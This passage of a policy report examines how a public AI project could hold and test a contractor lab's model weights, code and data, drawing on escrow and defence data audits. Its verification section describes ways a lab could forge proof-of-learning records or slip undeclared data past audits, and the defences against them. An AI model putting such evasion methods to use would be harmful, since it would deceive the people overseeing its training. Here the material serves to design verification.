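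Iron Mountain does not define "incomplete", which could cover anything from a missing library that anyone can download to the loss of half the source code. The 92% figure is more worrying for a successor. A missing setting is a minor nuisance while the developer is still helping, but it could delay the work for weeks once the developer has gone bankrupt or fallen out with the customer. If the 76% and the 92% describe the same deposits, at least about 16% were complete by Iron Mountain's standard and still needed the developer's help.

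These results also date from before anyone had corrected the faults. Iron Mountain says that it gets problems resolved before it stores the code, so a deposit that has been through the process should be much better than the average one on arrival. Faults in an untested deposit are not corrected this way. Iron Mountain's standard inspection consisted of opening the package and checking, for example, that it held the three CDs the developer had promised, with the right labels.

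More recent sales pages do not provide a better count. Escode's 2025 list includes much the same faults, such as missing files and missing build instructions, but does not say how common they are. Independent researchers would struggle to produce a figure because escrow agents keep deposits confidential. The 76% is therefore best taken as a warning that untested deposits often have faults, not as the chance that a particular deposit will fail.

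### Whether a stranger could maintain the code

A deposit can pass a full build and still leave its new owner unable to change the code safely. In *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, Weigl, Binder and colleagues tried to measure how safely a new owner could make changes. Their framework, developed in about 2013 by research groups in Vienna, Münster and Cologne, is software that examines a deposit and points a human reviewer to the parts most likely to cause trouble.

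The software first builds the program and compares the result with the version the customer received. It then looks for calls to outside services, which might shut down, and for compiled libraries that it cannot find in public collections, since a developer could use these to hide code. It also checks licences and looks for spelling and grammar errors in the code's explanatory comments.

To judge how hard the code is to understand, the framework uses cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths a program can take through a piece of code. Weigl and colleagues adjust it for comments with their own formula:

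CCC = CC / (1 + C/100)

Here CC is the cyclomatic complexity and C is the percentage of lines that are comments. A file with a complexity of 30 and no comments scores 30, while the same file with 50% comments scores 20. The reviewer starts with the files that score highest. The formula counts comments regardless of their quality, so a developer could lower a file's score by adding useless ones.

The case study used aTunes, an open-source music player with 81,915 lines of code. It built successfully, and the rebuilt files matched the official release once the researchers used the right version of the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and ignored details such as the time of the build. They did not build the versions for other operating systems. The code was simpler than average for the open-source projects they compared it with, and had about the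 usual proportion of comments.

Even so, the review found gaps. The deposit didn't describe the program's overall architecture, which the researchers thought would slow down anyone trying to understand the design. It also lacked some outside tools that aTunes needs on Linux, though it included them for Windows and Mac. The framework flagged 71 files that appeared to call web services, which can't be placed in escrow with the code. For aTunes, these services supported only optional features, such as fetching information about a song.

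The software also made mistakes. It reported that four files had comments in Hungarian when all the comments were in English, so a person still has to check its findings.

aTunes was an easy test. Its developers had published the code for strangers to use, whereas a private company writes for its own staff and may have a reason to leave things out. The researchers also stopped at judging whether somebody could maintain the program, and did not ask a new team to try. The missing architecture description is still a useful warning for a public project, because a contractor lab's engineers carry much of that knowledge in their heads.

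### What the US military checks

Defence programmes offer more experience, because the government takes delivery of the files and can inspect them at any time. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined how five programmes do this: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. GAO chose systems with known data-rights problems, so its findings show what can go wrong after delivery but cannot give a failure rate for the whole defence department.

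All five programmes found it slow and laborious to check everything they received. The Stryker programme received at least 1,274 items under one contract to add a new gun system to the vehicle, and assigned one person to review them. Officials were not sure that the programme had reviewed every item. The submarine programme had no dedicated team, and its staff struggled to confirm that deliveries were complete and accurate because the boat has so many subsystems.

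On the F/A-18 program, two people check 5% of the items in each delivery and send the whole delivery back if they find one error. They reject 80% of deliveries because of improper markings (the labels showing who may see or use a file) rather than missing content.

That rate may make the deliveries seem worse than they were, because a single error is enough for rejection. In a delivery of 400 items, the staff would check 20. If 8% of the items were wrong and the errors fell at random, they would reject about 80% of such deliveries. Sampling is also weak at finding rare but serious faults. It would have only a 5% chance of catching one bad file among the 400, and no chance of catching a file the contractor had left out. To find missing files, the staff need to check the delivery against a list of what it should contain.

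The department must respect even a wrong marking until any dispute over it is resolved, so a complete file might still be unavailable to a successor. Officials told GAO that corrections can take months or even years. Maintenance crews are sometimes the first to discover that a file is missing or wrongly marked.

One official said that the data the F-35 programme reviews are often out of date, because the contractor delivers fixed copies from systems that keep changing. The programme has custody of those copies, but to see the current version it pays for access to the contractor's own systems, an arrangement something like a service contract.

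The Littoral Combat Ship shows that whether technical data is complete depends on what it will be used for. The ship's contracts required data packages sufficient to build and test a ship without the original developer's help. But its maintenance crews rely on the manufacturers of individual parts, who own the rights to the repair data. When a crane motor broke, the repair firm would not replace it without the manufacturer present, and the crew waited two and a half weeks.

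Better tools would help, and parts of the department have built some. An Air Force software tool searches old contracts to find out what data the government already has rights to, and it saved the Global Hawk drone programme an estimated $1.75 million in labour. By February 2025 only the tool's developers could access it, because no single programme wanted to pay for something that benefited all of them. Deciding who pays should be easier for a public project with one contract.

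The department has since replaced its 1993 inspection rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5010.12* (2025) requires data managers to verify that each delivery meets the contract and that staff can open and use it with the software they have chosen. It also requires an inspection of final data packages. These rules are sensible, but they do not provide more time or staff, which the five programmes in GAO's audit were short of. On this evidence, a government with custody will often fail to test what it holds unless it sets aside staff and money for testing.

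### Data that nobody ordered

A delivery can meet the contract and still lack what the government needs, if the contract didn't ask for it. The law firm Burr & Forman says contracting officers have often failed to specify deliveries because they wrongly believed the standard data-rights clauses already required delivery.

GAO cites a Defense Department survey of programme offices that covered more than 200 programmes. Half of the offices that responded said that gaps in their data or rights had hindered competitive bidding or the government's own maintenance. Most had been unable to overcome the barriers to getting what they needed. The survey does not show how many deliveries were incomplete, because it relies on managers' own reports and does not separate missing files from missing rights.

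The Department of Defense's *Pilot Program on Intellectual Property Evaluation for Acquisition Programs* (2023) reports a follow-up survey with 201 responses. About 15 programmes (7.5%) had used escrow, of which 11 saw no effect on their goals and four saw a positive one. About half of respondents had bought source code or other critical software tools, and 77% of those reported a positive effect. The comparison is unfair to escrow, as the department partly acknowledges, because a deposit may do nothing visible until a release event. For the same reason, the department has very little experience of whether its escrow deposits work.

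DoD OIG's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025), mentioned earlier, shows that a buyer can lack data because it never ordered them. The auditors picked four programmes from 63, again not at random, and examined what the Air Force had asked for, but did not test whether the deliveries were complete. One of the four makes a tail kit for the B61-12 nuclear bomb. Its contracts included an option to buy a data package that would have let other companies compete to maintain the kit. The Air Force never took up the option, which staff attributed to budget cuts, and it now depends on the original manufacturer.

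Earlier staff on the same programme had also accepted restrictive markings that they could have challenged, and their successors tried to challenge them too late. On the other programmes that lacked evidence, the people who made the early decisions had often moved on. Staff working on an upgrade to the KC-46A tanker thought somebody might have asked in 2011 what data the aircraft needed, but they could not access the records.

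The fourth programme, for a new airborne command post, did better. Its staff included a virtual model of the aircraft and its parts in the request for bids, and required each bidder to return a comparable model showing the rights it proposed to grant. A public AI project could similarly draw a diagram of a training system and ask each lab to mark what it would hand over and on what terms. The project could then check later deliveries against the marked diagram.

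### What verification is worth

A rough calculation shows how much a project might reasonably spend on testing. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the project will need the deposit, and that a working deposit would save it $500 million. The deposit's yearly value is the chance of needing it, times the chance that it works, times the loss avoided:

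- untested, working 25% of the time: 0.02 × 0.25 × $500 million = $2.5 million
- tested and corrected, working 90% of the time: 0.02 × 0.90 × $500 million = $9 million

On these figures, testing is worth up to $6.5 million a year to the project, but only if the lab has to correct the faults that tests reveal and testing keeps up with new versions.

The calculation sets the value of a faulty deposit at zero, which is too low. If it would still save the project $200 million, the untested deposit is worth $5.5 million a year and the tested one $9.4 million, so the benefit of testing falls to $3.9 million. The chance of needing the deposit matters more. A project that expects to replace its lab about once every five years has a 20% chance of needing the deposit in any year, which makes all these amounts ten times as large.

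Ordinary software tests cost very little by comparison. Codekeeper's plan with four rebuilds a year costs about $12,000. Testing a frontier model would cost far more because of the computing power it requires, but even $3.9 million would rent 1,000 processors for 54 days at the earlier price of $3 per processor-hour.

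## How to test held weights, code and data, and keep them current

An escrow agent can test ordinary software by building it and comparing the result with the program the customer uses. A model needs a separate test for each of the four uses, because a deposit with everything needed to run the existing model may still be useless for resuming its training. People who did not build the model should run the tests, on machines with no connection to the contractor lab. Otherwise the code may fetch a missing file from the lab's servers without anyone noticing that the deposit lacks it.

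### Running the model

The tester loads the held weights on independent machines, sends the same prompts to the held copy and the live service, and compares the answers. This shows whether the files work and whether they match the live model. A lab that had deposited last year's model would fail, even if that model ran without a fault. The project should choose the prompts after the deposit and mix them into ordinary traffic so the lab cannot prepare for them.

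Two copies of the same weights often give different answers to the same request, even when the tester sets the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a public model with 235 billion parameters. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

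The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The processors that run a model add thousands of numbers in parallel, and their software groups the numbers in whatever way is fastest.

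Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answers to the same request can vary because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. The software groups its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts finish, but the lab found that the same calculation on the same machine gives the same result every time when a model answers requests. The company wrote "batch-invariant" routines that always add in the same order, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with these routines, or 42 after some improvements.

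Other developers have since reduced that slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a leading Chinese lab's report on its models, describes batch-invariant routines for training and serving that lose little speed. *Detent* (2026) presents a method that runs at close to normal speed, and notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs, already have modes of this kind. Another system, LLM-42, uses fast routines first and redoes the work only where a check fails. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), its overhead depends mainly on how much of the traffic needs exactly reproducible answers. All these methods are for text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known equivalent that had been evaluated for text-to-image models.

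A project may not need special routines if its lab keeps good records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested unmodified serving software at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research organisation. Except with a few routines for weights compressed to whole numbers, the results matched to the last bit when the processor model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among processors stayed the same. Most of these conditions rarely change, so the lab would mainly have to log the batch size, one extra number for each pass through the model.

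Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary computer and exactly reproduces the results of several Nvidia processors, and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model. A project could in principle check a few answers this way without buying the lab's hardware, though checking a trillion-parameter model would be very slow.

Without such records, the tester needs a tolerance for differences between the held copy and the live service. It is better to give both the same text and compare their predictions for the next token than to compare whole answers, which usually diverge after the first different word. The tester first compares the live service with itself at busy and quiet times to measure its normal variation. Suppose its top prediction stays the same for 99% of prompts. Over 10,000 prompts, an equally good copy would rarely score below 98.7%, which is three standard deviations lower.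 A held copy that scored 97% would need an explanation, such as missing standing instructions or the wrong version of the weights.

### Fine-tuning to a set score

For the second test, the tester fine-tunes the held model on a new task, such as sorting letters to a health ministry by subject. The tester then measures the model's score on examples not used in the fine-tuning. The lab should learn what the task is only after making the deposit.

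The lab's engineers can then set the pass mark by fine-tuning their own copy with the same examples and the same amount of computing. They should do this several times because scores vary with the order of the examples. If five attempts average 84% with a standard deviation of 1 point, a pass mark of 81% allows for chance variation.

The tester should also fine-tune a public model on the task. If that model also reaches 84%, the task is too easy to distinguish a good deposit from a poor one.

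This test can find a fault that the first one misses. Labs often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to serve. If a lab deposited only the compressed weights, they would pass a comparison with the live service but give a successor a worse starting point for further training.

### Resuming a training run

The tester loads a checkpoint and resumes training with the held code and data until the next checkpoint. At each step, the tester compares the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, with the loss recorded in the lab's log.

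When training is resumed as a test, the loss should be compared at individual steps as well as in its general trend. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Its average training loss was 2.56 after 150 billion tokens and 2.66 after 250 billion, although its loss on a fixed set of unseen text fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The training loss rose because some stretches of the training data were harder to predict. A resumed run with the right data in the right order should reproduce such rises, whereas one with the wrong data might still produce a plausible curve.

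A successor can easily lose the order of the data, because standard software shuffles it differently when the number of processors changes. Donaghy and colleagues calculate the order from a starting number and the list of data files, so it is the same on any cluster. They also save the run's position in the data with each checkpoint. Engineering problems forced them to train in seven stretches, and after each restart they used hashes to check that the repeated steps matched the originals.

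Exact matching is harder in training than in serving. Some common routines for calculating how to adjust the weights depend on which part of a processor finishes first, and the processors must also combine their results. Different types of processor add numbers in different orders, treat very small numbers differently, and draw different random numbers from the same starting number. Donaghy and colleagues removed all these differences, so anyone can replay a training step on another type of Nvidia processor, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU and get the same bits.

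Their method made training about five times slower than ordinary optimised software on the same 48 processors. Calculating a hash of the training state at every step made it nearly seven times slower. At the earlier price of $3 per processor-hour, the 27.8 days of training would cost about $96,000, compared with about $14,000 at the ordinary speed. For a 90-day run on 10,000 processors, which would cost about $65 million, even a fivefold slowdown would add roughly $260 million, which no lab would accept just to make testing easier.

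*DeepSeek-V4* suggests that a lab can make training repeatable on its own kind of hardware with much less overhead. A project could therefore ask for an exact match on the lab's type of processor, to show that the deposit is complete, and an approximate match on the type a successor is likely to use.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a suitable measure for the approximate match, which they take from earlier work:

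error = distance between the replayed and recorded end points ÷ average distance that the two runs moved from the starting point

"Distance" here means straight-line distance, with each weight as one coordinate. Suppose the recorded segment moved the weights by 10.0 units, the replay moved them by 10.2, and the two ended 0.3 units apart. The error is 0.3 divided by the average movement of 10.1, or about 3%. To decide whether that is acceptable, the tester replays several segments known to be good, many times and on different machines, and sees how large the error usually gets.

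If a tolerance passes 99% of good replays and the tester replays 60 segments, there is a 45% chance that at least one good segment will fail. The tester should therefore replay any failed segment once more. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one good segment fails twice is about 0.6%.

Reinforcement learning needs a longer test, because a tester who resumes a run for only a few steps could miss a problem that appears later. The serving software generates the model's attempts at each task and the training code uses them to update the model, but the two programs may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, this mismatch caused the model's scores to collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the company corrected for the mismatch or eliminated it.

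### Proving how a lab trained its model

Replaying segments can also show whether the lab described its training truthfully. Researchers have worked on this since 2021, mainly to settle who owns a model or to enforce rules on AI development. Their methods, and the attacks on those methods, are useful to a project that does not fully trust its lab.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). A developer keeps the checkpoints from a training run and the data used between them, and a checker reruns the training between some of the checkpoints. Forging a record was supposed to take at least as much computation as honest training. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed how to forge one with much less, by altering data until training on it led to whatever checkpoint the forger had chosen.

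*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) helped to show that forgers could also exploit the tolerance for rounding errors. If a checker has to accept small differences, a forger can hide false steps among them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted the replay method to checking whether developers obey rules on large training runs. Choi and colleagues built on it with two defences. The first derives the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one document changes the whole order and a forger cannot design data to fit a particular checkpoint. The second relies on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it. The checker tests each checkpoint on a sample of the data the lab says it has just used, and looks for that temporary improvement.

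These tests take little enough compute to run on every segment, but they cannot detect data the lab has not declared, because the checker does not know what to look for. Replaying a segment that contains undeclared data would reveal it, but a lab could avoid detection by adding a modest amount to only a few segments. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because nobody knows in advance what data it will produce.

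*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the need for a tolerance in small models. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the close cases. An auditor who repeats the run on a different processor using those rounding decisions gets exactly the same weights. If their results still differ, they can find the first step where they diverged by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the run, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 steps.

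In 2026 Gensyn made exact replay work for a model trained on many processors. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that catches undeclared data with less computation. Their software keeps a signed record of every update to the model and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. It detected nearly all the data insertions, omissions and substitutions that were large enough to affect a model, including additions that Choi and colleagues' quick tests missed. However, the fast version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's machines, and assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with it.

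| Method | Largest language model tested | Extra cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any replays | Misses small additions of data |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | 20–40% more time for the trainer, plus a full replay by the auditor | Not adapted to training on many processors |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | Training costs five to seven times as much | Too slow for a frontier run |
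| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Relies on a tamper-proof program |

The largest of these models is about 1/500 the size of the trillion-parameter model described earlier, and Liu and Sharma measured their costs on two processors. A public project could adopt the ideas now, but it would have to pay for larger-scale trials.

Most of these methods require the checker to see the lab's data and code, which is no obstacle under custody. Under escrow, the lab might agree to tests in a data centre that both sides trust, an arrangement that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes for checking treaties. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the lab followed the declared steps but doesn't reveal the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such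 proofs can cover every update in a run, but they still take a great deal of computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that took 22 minutes for a single training step on 16 images, with a model of only 10 million parameters.

### What 60 random segments can show

Suppose a project divides its 90-day run into 6,000 segments of about 22 minutes, and 5% of them will not replay correctly because files are missing or the data is wrong. Each segment chosen at random has a 95% chance of passing. The chance that 60 segments all pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the tester will find at least one bad segment with probability

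1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Sixty segments are 1% of the run, so replaying them would cost about $650,000 in computing. The test is much less likely to catch rarer faults. If only 1% of the segments are bad, a 60-segment test has a 45% chance of finding one, and the tester would need to replay 299 to raise that to 95%.

Saving a 14-terabyte checkpoint for every segment would take 84,000 terabytes. Instead, the project could choose 60 moments in secret and tell the lab about each one only when it arrives, which would give the lab little opportunity to prepare special segments for the test. The lab would save a checkpoint at that moment and another 22 minutes later. All 120 checkpoints would take 1,680 terabytes, and the project could delete each pair after replaying the segment between them.

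A random check can still miss a whole stage of training. Suppose the lab trains a model on text for 90 days, then improves it with two weeks of reinforcement learning, but deposits only the material from the first stage. Every segment on the lab's list will replay perfectly, because the list leaves out the reinforcement learning.

To find such a gap, the tester must trace the weights through every segment of training, from the start to the model that people use. The hash of the weights at the end of each segment should match the hash at the start of the next, and the final hash should match that of the weights that passed the comparison with the live service. Hashing takes little compute, so the tester can check every segment. If the lab compresses the weights before serving them, it should deposit the software it uses, and the tester should repeat that step too.

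A lab might also join parts of two different runs, which would leave a sudden jump in the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends catching this with tests that need little compute, run on every segment. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test is suitable because the later checkpoints would show no memorisation of the data supposedly used before the join.

Even a complete chain covers only what the training run used. If the lab deposits text it has already cleaned and converted into tokens, but not the software that did this, every segment can still pass.

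### Training a small model from raw data

The fourth test therefore starts with raw data. The tester runs the held data pipeline on a random sample of the web pages and other documents the lab collected, and compares the result with the lab's cleaned version of that sample. The tester then trains a small model on the cleaned data, briefly applies reinforcement learning with the held environments and graders, and compares the model with a reference model that the lab trained in the same way. The tester can also check the graders separately by using them to rescore a few thousand old attempts and seeing whether the scores change.

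Gensyn's project shows why starting with raw data matters. It published everything needed to repeat its training run, but its text came from four public collections that other groups had already mostly filtered. A successor could use the release to train the same model again, but would not have the tools to prepare newly collected web pages. That is acceptable in an open research project, but it would be a serious gap in a contractor's deposit.

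A model of this size is cheap enough that the lab can train several reference models and measure how much they differ by chance. Training five copies like Gensyn's at ordinary speed would cost about $70,000. The lab and the tester should use the same number format. When Donaghy and colleagues trained one design on the same data in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, the final losses differed by about 0.2, which is as much as the 8-bit model's loss on unseen text fell between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens.

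The tester should also find out which faults the comparison can detect. One way is to damage a copy of the deposit, for example by switching off the filter that removes duplicate pages, and train another small model from it. If that model scores as well as the reference, the comparison would not detect a missing filter.

Some faults appear only after long training. In an earlier attempt at their model, Donaghy and colleagues saw the first sign of a fault at about 116 billion tokens, when the adjustments to the weights slowly began to grow in size. They traced it to a routine that was wrongly producing zeros. A test that stopped at 20 billion tokens would have missed it. Training a small model also cannot test whether the code will work across thousands of processors, so the project needs the resume test for that.

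### How old the tested copy will be

A deposit starts to go out of date during testing. Suppose the lab makes a deposit every 90 days and testing takes 30 days. Each deposit is 30 days old when it passes, and it remains the newest verified copy for 90 days, until the next one passes. Over that period its age rises from 30 to 120 days, so its average age is (30 + 120) ÷ 2, or 75 days.

How much this matters depends on the pace of AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). The table applies this rate to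 a lab that keeps up with the frontier.

| Schedule | Average age of verified copy | Greatest age | Lab's current time horizon, compared with the verified copy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days, 30 days of testing | 75 days | 120 days | 1.6 times on average, 2.1 at worst |
| Every 30 days, 10 days of testing | 25 days | 40 days | 1.2 times on average, 1.3 at worst |
| Every day, one day of testing | 1.5 days | 2 days | Almost the same |

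Under the quarterly schedule, a successor might therefore start with a model that can handle tasks only half as long as the lab's latest model can.

The comparison is rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the earlier doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and noted that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. At that slower rate, the lab's lead under the quarterly schedule would be about 1.3 times on average and 1.5 times at worst. Individual labs also improve in jumps, when they finish a new model. If a lab has released nothing since its last deposit, the held weights are still current, but the code for its next model may have changed every day.

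### Mirroring the lab's work continuously

A project could keep a mirror instead of waiting for periodic deposits. A mirror is a second repository that automatically receives each change to the code, data and graders, along with selected checkpoints. If the lab trained on computers the project owned, the working copy could serve as the mirror. Otherwise the lab would send changes over a network, as it would under the daily schedule suggested earlier for escrow.

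A mirror avoids the F-35 programme's problem with fixed copies of files that keep changing. It also gives the lab less chance to prepare a cleaned-up version for the tester, and lets the project discover a missing file within a day, while the engineer who left it out still remembers where it is.

The newest material in a mirror is untested, however, and some of it will not work, because engineers save unfinished code. A mirror also copies mistakes, so if somebody at the lab deletes a dataset, a simple mirror will delete it too. The project should keep old versions that the lab cannot erase, and mark the latest one that has passed each test.

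A successor also needs to know which versions of the weights, code and data belong together. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that link a model file's hash to the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware that produced it. If each checkpoint had such a record, the successor could find the matching code without asking the lab.

A project with a mirror could run quick tests every day and expensive ones less often. The costs below are illustrative and based on the trillion-parameter model and the earlier price for processors.

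| Test | When | Computing involved | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check hashes, build the code and process a sample of raw data | Daily | A few ordinary servers | Under $100 |
| Compare answers with the live service | At each release | 32 processors for a day | $2,300 |
| Fine-tune on a new task | At each major release | 256 processors for two days | $37,000 |
| Train a small model from raw data | Every three months | 48 processors for four days | $14,000 |
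| Replay 60 random segments | Spread over each large run | 1% of the run | $650,000 |

If the project did all this for one large run and four releases a year, two of them major, the computing would cost about $830,000, or close to 1.3% of the cost of the run. The wages of the people who investigate failures might well exceed the computing cost.

Periodic deposits still suit a lab that will not give its client a continuous view of unfinished work. The lab could send daily changes to an escrow agent, which could run the tests and report only the results. The agent would need much more computing power and expertise than the escrow companies described earlier normally provide.

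Neither arrangement captures material the lab keeps on other systems. The tester can look for these gaps by listing every file and outside service that a training run used and checking that each is in the repository.

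## Whether another lab could carry on from what was held

Tests can show that the held files work, but a successor would also have to decide what to change and what to try next. Sceptics doubt the files would help much with this. Some think customers rarely benefit from escrow at all, and others think difficult technical work depends on knowledge nobody has written down.

### The case that escrow is futile

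In *Source Code Escrow*, the lawyer Mezrich (2001) asked whether the practice was "an exercise in futility". He argued that it might be unnecessary because software has a short life, escrow agents seldom release deposits, and customers were moving to open-source programs. He also criticised the agents' terms on confidentiality, liability and indemnity.

The point about short lives applies even more strongly to a model's weights. His point about rare releases matters less to a public project that plans to invite competing bids every few years. Releases also become more common when suppliers are failing. SCL's *Shoring-up Escrow* (2009) reported that the escrow company NCC Group had seen a 220% increase in releases in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Without the starting number, this could still mean very few releases.

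Other critics doubt that the material would be usable. Weigl and colleagues cite a 2008 article by Helms and Cheng, who thought escrow was not worth the time and legal fees, partly because customers often could not use what they received. In *Placing SaaS Escrow*, a discussion published by the Association of Corporate Counsel, one company lawyer described refusing customers' requests for escrow and wrote that it was "nearly impossible for anyone to run a full production implementation" of the hosted software. A vendor's lawyer has a reason to say so, but the same difficulty could apply to a frontier model, which is also a hosted service with many parts.

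At least one customer has carried on from an escrow deposit. Trans World Entertainment, an American music retailer, bought 12,000 listening kiosks that ran on a small startup's software, and asked the startup to put the source code in escrow. The startup went bankrupt after the kiosks were in use, but Trans World got the code and kept the kiosks running, according to Business 2.0's *Keeping your source code safe* (2006). ASIS International's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) adds that Trans World had paid for a test of whether the code could be rebuilt and run, and puts the usual cost of escrow and testing at just under 5% of the cost of the code. But Trans World only had to maintain a finished product, which is much easier than developing a new AI model.

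*The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* treats missing know-how as a problem that money can solve. It suggests hiring programmers, sharing them with the vendor's other customers, or using a support firm set up by the vendor's former staff. A public project might be the only customer for its model, so it would have nobody to share programmers with.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

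The more serious objection comes from the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), who argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers stopped work and trained nobody to replace them, later designers would have to reinvent much of the craft, even with all the documents. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people have not written down and perhaps cannot.

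In 1942 the physicists working on the first atomic bomb thought that designing it would be fairly easy once they had the nuclear material. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

The two also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, as MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on judgement to know when to trust them. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

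The evidence most relevant to a successor lab concerns teams that started with somebody else's results.

| Team | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory | Access to Los Alamos's data and diagrams | Its first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, failed or disappointed, and its first success came in 1955 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed diagram and description of the American bomb | It took four years to build a near-copy, slightly longer than the original had taken |
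| Britain | A manual written from memory by scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | It took five years and had to change the design |
| Pakistan | Reportedly, a tested Chinese design | It took several years to master one part of the bomb |

These histories do not show how much of the delay was due to missing know-how, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce their own plutonium, and Livermore had chosen to try new designs. Many of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to emphasise judgement. But staff who favoured a ban did not deny its role, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists.

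There is also evidence against the argument. The first foreign bombs all seem to have worked at the first test. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information. They succeeded, but did not have to build the bomb. The Soviet team could also pursue fewer approaches because it knew which ones had worked for the Americans. Documents seem to help a successor more with choosing what to build than with the practical work of building it.

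### Fogbank

An organisation can even lose the ability to repeat its own work. In 2000 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The work required Fogbank, a secret material last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production plant, except for a small pilot facility.

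The NNSA recognised the risk at the start. It planned to practise in the pilot facility, develop a substitute material, and build the new plant early enough to relearn the process. But work at the pilot facility stopped for lack of money, the agency put off the substitute until 2007 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, and the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the difficulties cost $69 million, including $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

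TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a Los Alamos journal's account of the cause. Staff had reconstructed the process from old records, but the material they made was purer than the original and lacked an impurity the warhead needed. They had to change the process to put the impurity back.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it blamed the ordinary difficulty of starting production of a complex material. A commentary from the Center argued that poor planning did at least as much harm as the loss of trained staff, and GAO found that better management might have avoided the delay. Poor planning and the loss of staff both seem to have contributed. A better schedule would have left more time to find the impurity, but it would not have shown anyone that the impurity mattered.

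A successor could make a similar mistake with an AI lab's data pipeline. For example, a bug in a filter might let through many repeated pages of mathematics, and the repetition might happen to make the model better at mathematics. If the successor's engineers fixed the bug, the model they trained would be worse at mathematics, and they would find no explanation in the documentation.

### Obstacles for an AI successor

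A lab's researchers learn from failed runs which warning signs to take seriously. A log may show that they stopped training, restarted from a version saved two days earlier and lowered the learning rate, but not what had worried them or what else they had considered. They may also have abandoned an idea after a short chat that nobody saved. Without a record of why, another lab could waste months and a lot of computing power on the same idea.

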